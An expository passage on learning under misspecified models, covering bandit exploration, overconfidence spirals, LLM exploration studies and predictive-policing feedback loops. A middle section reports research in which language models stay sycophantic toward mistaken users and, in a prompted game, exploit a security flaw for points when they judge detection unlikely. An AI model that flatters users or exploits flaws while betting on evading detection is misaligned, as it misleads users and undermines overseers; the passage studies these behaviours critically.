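The seller in the earlier example behaves this way if w can only be 12 or 8, for which the best prices are 6 and 4. At a price of 6, average sales are 3.5. This is closer to the 2 predicted by w = 8 than to the 6 predicted by w = 12, so the sales support w = 8 and a lower price. At a price of 4, average sales are 6.5. This is closer to the 8 predicted by w = 12 than to the 4 predicted by w = 8, so the sales support w = 12 and a higher price. Under Thompson sampling, the seller ends up charging each price half the time. Revenue per period is 21 at the high price and 26 at the low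 one, so the seller earns about a tenth less than it would by always charging the low price. Demand stays the same throughout, though an outsider might think the prices change because demand is shifting.

If the seller instead overestimates how strongly customers react to price, sales can support whichever hypothesis led the seller to charge the current price. Suppose average sales are really 7.5 − 0.5p. At a price of 6, the seller sells 4.5 on average, which is closer to the 6 predicted by w = 12 than to the 2 predicted by w = 8. At a price of 4, the seller sells 5.5 on average, which is closer to the 4 predicted by w = 8 than to the 8 predicted by w = 12. Random variation in early sales then determines which price the seller settles on permanently, and average revenue is 5 higher per period at a price of 6 than at 4.

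The seller who underestimated customers' reaction settled at 5 when w could take any value, but the same error makes the seller switch endlessly when w can take only two. So whether a learner settles depends on which hypotheses it has available as well as on its error.

The policy matters less because, as Dai and colleagues point out, the signs of the drifts depend on the truth and the hypotheses, not on how the learner picks its actions. In the self-defeating example, a greedy learner would also play arm 1 in 60% of rounds, because its average drift must be zero too.

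### Overconfidence

People often misjudge their own ability and blame something else for the results. In 2018 Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack showed how this can start a spiral in which an overconfident person's actions produce data that reinforce the person's false beliefs.

In a simple example, a worker's average output is ability plus b times effort, where b is the productivity of effort. The true value of b is 1, but the worker doesn't know this. The worker also overestimates their own ability by an amount d and never questions this estimate. Effort has a cost, and the best level of effort equals b, so the worker sets effort to their current estimate of b.

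At effort e, output falls short of the worker's expectations by d. The worker blames the shortfall on unproductive effort and so estimates the productivity of effort at 1 − d/e. If d is 0.16 and the worker starts with an effort of 1, then sets effort equal to each new estimate, the estimates are 0.84, 0.81, 0.802 and so on, approaching 0.80. The worker ends up putting in somewhat too little effort, and output then matches expectations exactly.

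If d is 0.30, there is no such resting point. The estimates run 0.70, 0.57, 0.48, 0.37 and 0.19, and then the worker concludes that effort is useless and stops trying. Each cut in effort lowers the next estimate further because the worker has to explain the same shortfall with less effort. Once effort is zero, output no longer depends on b, and the worker gets no evidence that would correct the estimate.

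Underestimating one's ability does less damage. If d is −0.16, output is better than expected, the estimate of b rises, and the worker tries harder. The surplus is then spread over more effort, so the estimate settles at 1.14.

*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) shows the same asymmetry when the false belief is about someone else. In the model, an evaluator, such as a school or a manager, chooses how closely to assess a person, and closer assessment makes effort more rewarding. The evaluator has a fixed, wrong belief about the person's ability and learns about the productivity of effort. An evaluator who overestimates ability blames disappointing results on unproductive effort and assesses less closely. The person then works less, and the evaluator's estimate of the productivity of effort falls further. Several equilibria can exist, and in some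 of them a small error about ability produces a large error about the productivity of effort.

If the evaluator underestimates ability, there is a single equilibrium, but the prejudice persists in it. The paper's example is a school that believes a girl, Alice, is less talented than an equally able boy. Her good results surprise the school, which concludes that she is unusually good at studying. It then assesses her more closely, and she works harder. More data do not change the school's view of her talent, because it attributes each good result to her skill at studying.

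Echenique and Li suggest that a rule requiring impartial assessment of all groups could stop the downward spiral by setting a minimum level of assessment. Similarly, if the worker's effort never fell below 0.6, with d at 0.30, the estimate of productivity would stop falling at 0.5.

### Which beliefs can last?

In 2021 Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack proved that a learner can settle permanently only on a "uniform" Berk–Nash equilibrium. The extra condition deals with ties. If two hypotheses fit an action's results equally well but make different predictions, the log odds between them wander without drift, and the learner will at times be almost certain of each. So, roughly speaking, an action can last only if it is a best choice under each of the tied hypotheses. In some problems no action meets this condition, as in Nyarko's cycles.

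Jin's October 2026 paper deals with another kind of tie, in which several explanations predict the same results. Jin shows that if the hypotheses form a continuum, the data still determine which of these explanations the learner favors, although one might expect the prior to do so forever.

In Jin's main example, a worker wants to explain a disappointing career. The model has two unknowns between 0 and 1, ability q and circumstances c, and predicts that two measures of success will average q(c − d) and q(q − c), where d is a known constant. Both measures in fact average zero. There are two possible explanations: either q is 0 and c can be anything, or q and c both equal d, so that circumstances exactly cancel out a capable worker's efforts.

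Both explanations fit perfectly, but they differ in how many nearby hypotheses fit almost as well. Suppose the data rule out every hypothesis whose predicted averages are off by more than a small amount e. The hypotheses that remain around the first explanation form a strip, with q close to 0 and c free, whose area is proportional to e. Only a small patch remains around the second, because both q and c have to be nearly right, and its area is proportional to e². Since e shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, a hundred times as many observations make the first explanation's advantage about ten times as large. The worker ends up blaming lack of ability alone, whichever explanation the prior favoured, as long as the prior is smooth and gives some weight to every combination.

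Jin narrows Berk–Nash equilibrium by allowing only beliefs that survive this selection, and calls the result a singular equilibrium. Any action that a learner settles on must be a singular equilibrium. Some problems have none, so the learner keeps switching actions even if its model contains the truth. This is consistent with Easley and Kiefer's earlier theorem that beliefs converge under a correct model, because the theorem allows exceptions for a set of truths with zero prior probability.

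A learner might try to protect itself by allowing that all its hypotheses may be wrong, but the evidence that this helps is mixed. Lanzani (2025) showed that when a learner's distrust of its model depends on how badly the model has fitted, that distrust can make the learner start to cycle. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, studies games between players who treat their beliefs about each other as approximations. Fewer outcomes can persist when players get more informative feedback about what the others did, but making the players more averse to uncertainty does not consistently have this effect.

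In single-person problems like the ones above, a false model can never beat knowing the best action. But in games, learners with false models can earn more than correctly informed opponents, so they need not die out. He and Libgober (2020), in *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability*, describe players who wrongly think that an outcome depends only on their own moves. Their stubbornness can make correctly informed opponents give way, which can let the stubborn players earn more.

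### Do language models fall into these traps?

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to language models, including their sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Developers commonly train these systems on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to be agreed with, so ratings can teach sycophancy. The paper goes further and argues that a system with a false model of what people reward could stay sycophantic even where honesty earns better ratings.

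In the model, the system either agrees with a mistaken user or corrects them. Agreeing wins approval with probability s and correcting with probability h. The system assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. It therefore has a single unknown, θ, the chance that agreeing wins approval, and takes the chance for correcting to be 1 − θ. If it agrees in a fraction f of cases, the best-fitting value is

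θ = f × s + (1 − f) × (1 − h)

The system agrees if θ is above 0.5 and corrects if it is below.

Suppose agreeing wins approval 70% of the time (s = 0.7) and correcting wins it 90% of the time (h = 0.9). A system that always agrees concludes that θ is 0.7, infers that correcting would win approval only 30% of the time, and keeps agreeing. A system that always corrects concludes that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. Both actions are Berk–Nash equilibria, although correcting is better. If s is 0.2 and h is 0.4, the system switches back and forth, because each action wins approval less than half the time and the system infers that the other would win it more than half the time. Correcting is the only lasting outcome if h is above 0.5 and s is below it. A system with a correct model would settle on correcting whenever h is greater than s.

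These are the same three regimes as in the two-arm problem. Xu and colleagues apply the same equations to hallucination, meaning confident false statements, by replacing "agree" with "answer fluently but falsely" and "correct" with "answer truthfully".

To test the predictions, the experimenters gave language models a repeated choice. In each round a user stated a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose "agree" or "correct". It received a score of 1 or 0, with probabilities the experimenters had set. The prompt included instructions to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to look at the history of the last ten rounds to see what was actually rewarded. Each run lasted 50 rounds, with ten runs for each of 100 combinations of s and h. The six models were Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano. The study,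 including a second experiment on deception, comprised more than 30,000 runs and 1.5 million interactions.

The results largely matched the theory:

| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Predicted | Observed late in the runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Corrects | Median rate of agreeing near zero |
| Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Agrees | Almost always agreed |
| Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | Sticks with either | Rates of agreeing varied widely between runs |
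| Below 0.5 | Below 0.5 | Keeps switching | Switched more often than in the other cases |

### Beliefs or just behaviour?

These results show that the models behaved as the theory predicts, but not that they held the false belief the theory describes. Xu and colleagues recorded only the models' actions, and a much simpler learner would produce the same table.

Suppose a greedy learner rates the two answers separately, without assuming that their chances of approval add up to 1. It remembers ten rounds and gives any answer it hasn't tried in that time a 50% chance of approval. If agreeing wins approval 70% of the time, the learner keeps agreeing, because 70% beats 50%, and never finds out that correcting would win 90% of the time. If both answers do badly, it drops whichever one it is using. Once it forgets the bad results, the dropped answer's rating returns to 50% and the learner switches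 back. The boundaries fall at 0.5, as in the paper. This learner's model contains the truth, but the learner still does poorly because it chooses greedily and forgets old results, like the greedy learners in earlier sections.

Two tests could distinguish these explanations. After the model has agreed with the user for many rounds and won approval in 70% of them, the experimenters could ask it how often correcting would win approval. The paper's theory predicts an answer of about 30%, while the simpler learner would answer about 50%. The experimenters could also give the model a prewritten history of eight rounds of agreeing, six of them approved, and two rounds of correcting, both approved. In the paper's model, six of the ten rounds favour agreement, so θ is 0.6 and the system agrees. A learner that rates the answers separately, starting from a uniform prior, would estimate 0.70 for agreeing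 and 0.75 for correcting, so it would correct the user.

The second experiment is weaker evidence. The models chose between reporting a security flaw, for a certain 10 points, and exploiting it, for 100 points if they escaped detection and −100 if they were caught. Exploiting earns more points on average if the chance of being caught is below 0.45. In the theory, the learner can only believe that this chance lies within a fixed range, and its best-fitting belief is the value in that range closest to the truth. If the top of the range is 0.1 and the true chance is 0.8, the learner believes 0.1. It expects 80 points from exploiting and keeps doing it, although it loses 60 points a round on average.

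Xu and colleagues imposed these ranges through the prompt. They told the "overconfident" models that they believed the risk was below 10% and "rarely update this belief, even after failures". These models exploited the flaw almost every time, even when the chance of being caught was close to 1. The "pessimistic" models were told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was their highest priority, and they almost never exploited the flaw, even when the chance was zero. Xu and colleagues present this as evidence that behaviour depends on prior beliefs and not on actual risk, but a model that simply followed its instructions would behave the same way.

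The experimenters gave a third group of models more freedom, telling them to estimate the risk from how often they had been caught but to keep the estimate between 0.1 and 0.6. These models exploited the flaw less often as the real risk rose, but many still exploited it sometimes after the risk had passed 0.45. This is consistent with the theory, but the ten-round memory could also explain it, since a model that has reported honestly for ten rounds no longer has any record of being caught.

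The experiments also took place entirely within the prompt, so the models' weights never changed, whereas sycophancy in deployed systems develops during training. To connect the two, Xu and colleagues cite work that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian updating. That makes the comparison reasonable, but it is still an analogy. They call sycophancy and deception "structural necessities", but their theorems support this only for a system that has the assumed false model, and whether language models have it is still an open question.

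As a remedy, the paper proposes restricting what a system can believe, for example by building in a component that can never output a risk estimate below some minimum. In the security game, a minimum above 0.45 would make exploitation look unprofitable whatever the system observed. But this threshold depends on the payoffs. If a successful exploit earned 1,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.9, and a system with a minimum of 0.5 would go back to exploiting the flaw. The restriction also makes the model deliberately misspecified. That may be acceptable for deception, which designers want to rule out anyway, but for an ordinary risk, such as trying a new treatment, it would stop the learner from discovering that the danger was small.

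## How much exploration keeps beliefs reliable, and what does it cost?

A learner explores enough when the information it gathers about each hypothesis that could change its decision grows without limit. This can take very few trials. When two arms' average payoffs differ by half the standard deviation of the noise, about 110 trials of the worse arm in a million rounds are enough. But those trials give only a rough estimate of that arm's average payoff, and a precise one can take thousands of times as many. Exploration also can't correct a wrong model, because more data can only show which of the learner's hypotheses fits least badly.

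### How much information is enough?

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average amount that one result adds to the log odds of the truth against a false hypothesis. Suppose an arm's payoffs have normal noise with variance 1, and the learner wants to know whether their mean is 0.5 or 1. Each trial adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 on average. Ten trials add 1.25, which typically turns even odds into about 3.5 to 1. A hundred trials add 12.5, which typically turns them into more than 250,000 to 1. If the learner stops trying the arm after ten trials, the total stays at 1.25, however much it learns about other arms.

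So the learner has to keep trying the arm, but it can do so less and less often. If it tries the arm in round t with probability 1/t, it makes about 14 trials on average in the first million rounds, and the number keeps growing without limit. If the probability is 1/t², it makes fewer than two trials on average even if it runs forever, and it may never find out which mean is right.

The learner's actions have to vary. Keskin and Zeevi show that small disturbances to the actions can prevent a certainty-equivalence learner from getting stuck, while similar fluctuations in the unknown quantity itself may not. They also found that the learner can do without deliberate experiments by basing each estimate on a limited stretch of recent data. Estimates from few observations stay noisy, and the noise keeps the actions varying. The estimates still become accurate in the long run if the learner adjusts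 the length of that stretch properly.

### Three ways to keep testing

Herbert Robbins noticed in 1952 that a greedy learner can get stuck on an inferior arm, and proposed forced trials at times fixed in advance. A common variant chooses an arm at random in a small fraction of rounds and acts greedily in the rest. Forced trials don't depend on the learner's beliefs, so a bad prior can't stop them, and random ones have known selection probabilities, which reweighting methods need. But forced trials test a clearly inferior arm as often as one that is nearly the best.

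Upper-confidence-bound rules aim their tests better. In versions without a planned end, the allowance for an arm with m trials is √(2 ln t / m), where t is the number of rounds so far. This creeps up while the learner leaves the arm alone. Take two arms with unit noise and a gap of 0.5 between their means. Once the better arm has many trials, the learner goes back to the worse one whenever its allowance exceeds 0.5, which keeps m close to

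2 ln(t) / 0.25 = 8 ln(t)

That gives the 110 trials in a million rounds mentioned above.

Thompson sampling explores without an explicit allowance for it. While the learner neglects an arm, its posterior for that arm stays wide, so a random draw will sooner or later make the arm look best. By Han's formula, the learner tries the worse arm about equally often from one large sample to the next. This exploration depends on the prior, because the learner never tries an arm it is certain is worse.

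Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, ran each of these rules 1,000 times, with 500 rounds per run. The best arm's probability of success was about 0.2 higher than that of the others. Regret is the payoff lost compared with always playing the best arm, so a learner that never played it would have a regret of about 100.

| Rule | Average regret | Runs that never played the best arm in the second half |
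|---|---|---|
| Upper confidence bound | 17.6 | 1.1% |
| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% |
| Greedy with some random choices | 45.0 | 23.0% |
| Greedy | 48.5 | 46.5% |

The random choices must have been rare, since nearly a quarter of those runs missed the best arm for 250 rounds. More random choices would have made finding it more likely, but a learner that keeps choosing at random in a fixed share of rounds keeps losing payoff at a fixed rate.

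### Why it can't be cheaper

Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no rule can do much better than 8 ln(n) trials in this example, if it is to work well whatever the arms' true means are. Let D be the divergence between the worse arm's payoffs and the better arm's. Consider any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every power of n, the number of rounds, in every problem of the family. In long runs, it must try the worse arm at least about

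ln(n) / D

times on average. With unit noise and a gap of 0.5, D is 0.125, so the bound is 8 ln(n), which the optimistic rule matches.

The argument compares a world where the arm is worse than its rival with one where it is slightly better. In the second world, a learner that neglects the arm loses payoff in almost every round. After m trials of the arm, a record typical of the first world is about e^(−mD) times as likely in the second. A learner that stops trying the arm after seeing such a record would, in the second world, suffer a loss proportional to n with probability of about e^(−mD). To keep its average regret there small, it has to reduce that probability to around 1/n, which requires mD to be about ln(n).

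A greedy learner sometimes tries the worse arm only once. This does not contradict the theorem, because the greedy policy does badly in other problems, where it drops the better arm after poor early results.

### The price of a precise estimate

For the same two arms, these are the approximate results over a million rounds:

| How often the learner plays the worse arm | Trials | Regret | Standard error of its average |
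|---|---|---|---|
| As rarely as the bound allows | 110 | 55 | 0.095 |
| With probability 1/√t in round t | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| In 5% of rounds | 50,000 | 25,000 | 0.0045 |
| In half of rounds | 500,000 | 250,000 | 0.0014 |

The learner in the top row is almost certain which arm is better, but it can't distinguish a gap of 0.4 from one of 0.6. Each trial of the worse arm adds 0.5 to the regret, so m trials add 0.5m, and the squared standard error is 1/m. The product of the regret and the squared standard error is 0.5 in every row. Halving the standard error therefore always requires four times as much regret, regardless of when the trials take place.

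Several theorems extend this trade-off to harder problems. *Privacy Preserving Adaptive Experiment Design* (2024) proves a limit on how accurately an experimenter can estimate a treatment's effect on each type of person for a given amount of regret, and gives a method that reaches it. A parameter between 0 and 1 shifts the method from only estimating effects to only minimizing regret. *Beyond ATE* (2025) describes the "exchange rate" between participants' welfare and knowledge, which is worst when treatments differ greatly for many people. In the two-arm example, the exchange rate is the gap. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) and *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) find the same conflict when one person's treatment also affects their neighbours.

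*Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* (2026) concludes that balancing reward and accuracy is not fundamentally harder than pursuing either alone. This conclusion is about how fast a learner can find the best compromise, which still gives up some of both. Once somebody has decided how much accuracy is worth, the learner can find that compromise about as fast as it could find the best arm.

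The value of accuracy depends on what happens after the experiment. *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (2024) notes that a successful experiment ends with someone giving one treatment to the whole population. Suppose the average outcomes of two treatments differ by 0.1, the noise has standard deviation 1, and a company will give the apparent winner to a million people. Compared with giving everyone the better treatment, splitting 1,000 participants evenly loses 50 during the experiment. It also picks the wrong treatment 5.7% of the time, for an expected later loss of about 5,700. Using 2,000 participants is worthwhile here, because it raises the loss during the experiment to 100 but reduces the expected later loss to about 1,300.

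Adaptive rules don't always improve the final choice either. *Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (Che, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) simulated 241 settings based on 78 ASOS experiments, where effects changed from day to day. The adaptive rules often did worse than an even split because they followed early results that didn't last. A version of Thompson sampling designed for finding the best arm beat the even split in only 51.8% of settings. A method that was given information about how conditions would vary, and used it to plan the remaining batches, beat the even split in 60.5%.

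### Repairing the seller's rule

The greedy seller from the earlier example gets stuck at a price of 1, where the two demand curves cross, and its loss then grows in proportion to the number of customers. Harrison and colleagues tested two fixes, starting with equal probability on the two curves. They expressed the loss as a multiple of the ideal profit from one customer.

One repair bars prices near 1 and otherwise lets the seller choose greedily. Over 10,000 customers, the average loss was 39.6 when the seller had to stay at least 0.05 away from 1, 18.3 at a minimum distance of 0.10, and 6.9 at 0.20. At 0.20, the loss had stopped growing by about the thousandth customer. The chances of a sale under the two curves differ by 0.12 at a distance of 0.20 but only 0.03 at 0.05, so each customer provides roughly sixteen times as much information at the larger distance. The seller loses slightly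 more at the start, 0.8 instead of 0.6 after ten customers. A minimum distance of 0.25 would be too large. If the steep curve is true, it would exclude the best price, 0.78, and the seller would lose a small amount on every customer forever.

The other repair lets the seller charge any price but makes it experiment whenever its belief comes close to the sticking point of 2/3. The best version tested charged 0.50 whenever the belief was within 0.3 of that point. At this price, a customer buys 95% of the time under the steep curve and 65% under the flat curve, so a single refusal multiplies the odds of the flat curve by seven. Each test costs up to 0.4 of a customer's ideal profit, but the seller needs few of them. The total loss over 2,000 customers was 4.1.

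When the seller used 1 itself as the experimental price, the loss rose to 144. An experiment is useful only if the hypotheses predict different results, and at a price of 1 they predict the same result. A seller who starts at even odds is already within 0.3 of the sticking point, so it charges 1 to the first customer, learns nothing, and charges 1 to everyone else. That price loses about 8% of the ideal profit if the steep curve is true and 6% if the flat one is, which averages 144 over 2,000 customers.

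Thompson sampling also avoids this trap. It draws one of the two curves and charges the best price for that curve, either 0.78 or 1.33, so it never charges 1.

The repaired seller's loss stops growing, whereas regret in the two-arm problem has to grow with ln(n). The seller's best price under either curve also distinguishes the curves, so once the seller has found it, ordinary sales keep confirming the answer without further loss. In the two-arm problem, playing the better arm reveals nothing about the worse one, so the learner has to keep trying the worse arm to check that it is worse, which adds to its regret.

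Both repairs require the seller to know where the uninformative price or belief is. Harrison and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the barred zone beyond two curves. They are more hopeful about the other repair, because a seller with many hypotheses could still experiment whenever it noticed its learning had slowed.

### When exploration is free

A greedy learner sometimes explores without meaning to because its cases vary. Suppose a doctor always gives each patient whichever of two drugs seems better for them. The drugs' benefits are a × x and b × x, where x is a patient characteristic spread evenly between −1 and 1. If the doctor believes that a is larger than b, patients with positive x get the first drug and patients with negative x get the second. If the doctor believes the opposite, the groups swap drugs, so each drug goes to about half the patients either way. After 1,000 patients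 with unit noise, the standard error for each of a and b is about 0.08.

In 2021 Hamsa Bastani, Mohsen Bayati and Khashayar Khosravi proved a general version of this. Their condition, covariate diversity, requires the cases sent to each of two options to vary in every relevant direction, however the learner's estimates divide them. If this condition holds and the two options' payoffs depend linearly on the cases' characteristics, the greedy policy's regret grows at the slowest possible rate.

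The condition fails if each drug also has an effect that is the same for every patient. A few bad results could convince the doctor that this shared effect is 3 points worse for the second drug, when differences between patients can shift the comparison by at most 2 points. The doctor would then never prescribe the second drug, so the estimate of its effect would never improve. The three therefore proposed a learner that starts greedy, checks whether its data are still informative about every option, and begins deliberate exploration only if they are not.

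### When a test cannot be undone

These calculations apply only if the learner survives its mistakes. Suppose each exploratory trial has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the learner. Over a million rounds, a learner that made 110 such trials would survive with probability 0.90, and one that made 2,000 would survive with probability 0.14. Because exploration has to continue without limit, the probability of surviving forever is zero, even if the number of trials grows only logarithmically.

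In 2021, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved a much broader result about agents guaranteed to approach the best achievable performance in every environment that a computer program could generate. At any moment, some environment fits everything the agent has seen and offers a great reward for an action it has been avoiding. To keep the guarantee, the agent has to try that action, and the same is true of every other action. If one of them is fatal in the real environment, the agent will eventually try it. Under an assumption that roughly rules out prospects approaching the maximum possible reward, the agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

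This is the reverse of the problem with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic agent, which avoided harmless experiments because it believed they were fatal. An agent cannot learn from its data which of these situations it is in, because finding out requires taking the action. Cohen and colleagues suggest getting the information from a mentor who already has it. Their agent hands control to the mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching, and otherwise makes its own decisions. It has a weaker guarantee, which is only that it will do about as well as the mentor in the long run, and it is only as safe as the mentor is.

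### Do language models explore enough?

Language-model agents often have to choose their own data, for instance when deciding which experiment to run next. Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models explore in-context?*, gave models simple bandit problems. According to Gurjar and colleagues' summary, only one of 32 prompt designs led to robust exploration. That design combined GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning and a separate program's summary of the history.

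Early commitment still appeared in later models. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4, GPT-5 and a small Qwen model assign 50 arithmetic questions to two helpers, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. In many runs a model sent nearly all the questions to one helper, sometimes the worse one, even though the prompt included a note that a helper with few attempts might be underexplored. A model that explored well could still pick the worse helper, because even with 25 questions each, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 0.14, larger than the true gap of 0.10. The stronger evidence of too little exploration is that the models settled on a helper within the first few rounds, when they had almost no data on either.

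In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 chose between two identical options and almost always started with the one the prompt called X. When their output had little randomness, they switched options after only 3% to 9% of losses.

More trials would not fix every failure, though. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models 60 noisy measurements to find the best of 160,000 candidates. The models could use each measurement to test a new candidate or repeat an old one. They had no tools and saw the full record before each round. The study compared them with a simple script that tries small changes to its best candidate so far. One set of candidate values was artificial, and another, GB1, came from real protein data with disguised names. The best candidate in each set had a value of 8.76.

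| | Artificial: repeats | Artificial: final pick | GB1: repeats | GB1: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple script | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

Three of the models spent most of their budget re-testing what they already had. Gemini 3.1 Pro re-tested too little on the artificial landscape, where it explored about as well as the script but often chose a winner based on one lucky reading. GPT-6.1 Sol was roughly level with the script on the protein data. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because Karim and Keon set the script's number of repeats after seeing which worked best. This could explain the small differences on the artificial landscape, but not final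 picks of about 1 against 6.

The number of trials can therefore be a misleading measure of exploration. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made about 24 times as many probes as Llama-3.1-8B, but models that probed more did not reliably get better results.

### Where the difficulty lies

Reasoning seems to help models interpret data more than it helps them choose what to collect. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which one of four buttons lit up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. Players tested buttons, then named the odd one out. Extended reasoning reduced the success lost through poor conclusions by 10.9 percentage points and the success lost through poor tests by 3.0. Every model chose its tests less well than the human players did. The best strategy in this game is to keep testing the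 button that currently looks most likely to be the odd one out, so the models' worse choices aren't evidence that they explored too little. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence.

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, compared the plans and actions of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, as they chose batches of simulated experiments from seven chemical and biological datasets. Exploration came up in 92% of their written reasoning, yet the models picked candidates close to those already in the record and avoided the ones about which least was known. Telling them to explore had no measurable effect. When the experimenters removed the record from the prompt and made the data available only through a statistical tool, the models' choices became about as exploratory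 as Thompson sampling. The results did not clearly improve, perhaps because some of the datasets reward a local search.

The same study tested whether the models' beliefs followed the rule that a Bayesian's expected future belief equals its present one. The beliefs moved too far with each new batch of data and then tended to move back. An agent that overreacts like this will also drop a good option too readily after one bad result.

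An arm's name can also act as a prior. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, gave three models a choice of three arms with no noise, so one trial of each was enough to find the best. When the arms had random names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B had about the same regret as an upper-confidence-bound rule, 15% of the maximum. When the worst arm was called "Highest" and the best "Lowest", Qwen's regret rose to 71–90%, while Gemini's stayed at 17–27%. Labels are usually informative, so trusting them isn't irrational. But a learner that trusts a label so much that it never tries another arm cannot discover that the label is false, like the greedy learner with a poor prior.

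The simplest remedy is to let a program do the calculation. Choi and colleagues tested this on the small Qwen model, with helpers who were right 60% and 40% of the time. With the ordinary prompt, 50% of runs ended with the model mostly using the worse helper in the last ten rounds. Giving the model the upper-confidence-bound formula reduced that share to 23%, and giving it the computed scores reduced it to zero.

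Training can also help. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models improved at bandit problems when trained either to imitate expert play or to learn from rewards, and that learning from rewards carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of bandit. It also warns that training can bias models towards exploiting what already works.

Another remedy is to have the model start again, without an early success to hold it back. *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on search problems with traps that look good early on. On one problem, GPT-5 achieved 62% of the score of a program a few lines long when given 36 queries, and 79% when given 60. Splitting a fixed query budget among several separate attempts and keeping the best result improved the models' scores, though the paper proves that this could not help an ideal searcher on these tasks.

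## Where have these loops been found in working systems?

Lending provides the clearest measurement, because one lender approved some loans at random and could compare them with its ordinary approvals. In policing and online recommendation, the evidence for a complete loop comes mostly from simulations. Field studies have confirmed individual steps of the loop. For example, they have shown that sending patrols to a place changes what the police record there.

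Decisions can shape records in three ways. Some outcomes are visible only for the option the learner chose, as when a bank sees repayment only from the people it lends to. Other records depend on what somebody looked for, as when police log the offences that officers notice on patrol. A decision can also change the outcome the learner is trying to predict, as when a patrol deters a burglary. Computer scientists call this performative prediction.

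### An urn in place of a police force

Predictive policing software uses past crime records to tell officers where to patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. The officer adds another ball of that colour only if the patrol finds a crime.

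Suppose a patrol is equally likely to find a crime in either district. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level determined by chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, extreme splits are rarer, but that share still ends below 29% or above 71% in about one run in twenty.

The long-run share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls, so its average equals the starting share. If old patrol habits left 30 records in district A and 10 in district B, A will get 75% of patrols on average in the long run, even though the districts are identical.

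If the crime rates differ, the urn ends up sending nearly all patrols to the district with the higher rate. When a patrol finds a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B, B's share approaches 100% with probability 1. But this may take an extremely long time, because each time A's count doubles, B's grows by a factor of only about 2.14. If the counts start equal, A's would have to grow more than three-billion-fold before B led by nine to one.

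This happens faster when the districts' crime rates differ more and records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues also ran the urn model with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for two districts of Oakland, California. Each record had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate software that relies on recent data. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, although that district had only 56.7% of the crime.

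### The missing patrols

The urn model misjudges crime rates because it counts crimes but not patrols. Suppose A has had 900 patrols and B 100, and each patrol had a 10% chance of finding a crime. The records will show about 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, so A will appear to have nine times as much crime. Dividing each count by the number of patrols gives a rate of about 10% for both.

Bayes' rule does this division automatically if the history is complete. Starting from a uniform prior, a learner given the results of all 1,000 patrols would estimate the two rates at 10.1% and 10.8%. It would not need to correct for how the officer chose where to go, because that choice was ignorable. The urn has no ball for a patrol that found nothing, so it leaves out most of the evidence that A is an ordinary district.

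If the software has only crime counts, its users can still apply Horvitz–Thompson weighting, based on the probability of a patrol in each district. Ensign and colleagues propose a version that discards records instead of weighting them. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and adds the new record only if the two balls differ in colour.

If 90% of the balls are red and both crime rates are 10%, the chance of adding a ball on a given day is now the same for each colour:

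- Red: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009
- Black: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the repaired urn settles at 52.4% of patrols for B, matching B's share of the crime. Ensign and colleagues also tested the filter in year-long simulations of the algorithm used by PredPol, a leading seller of predictive policing software. Patrol shares varied greatly from run to run without the filter, but stayed around the right values with it, though still with some noise.

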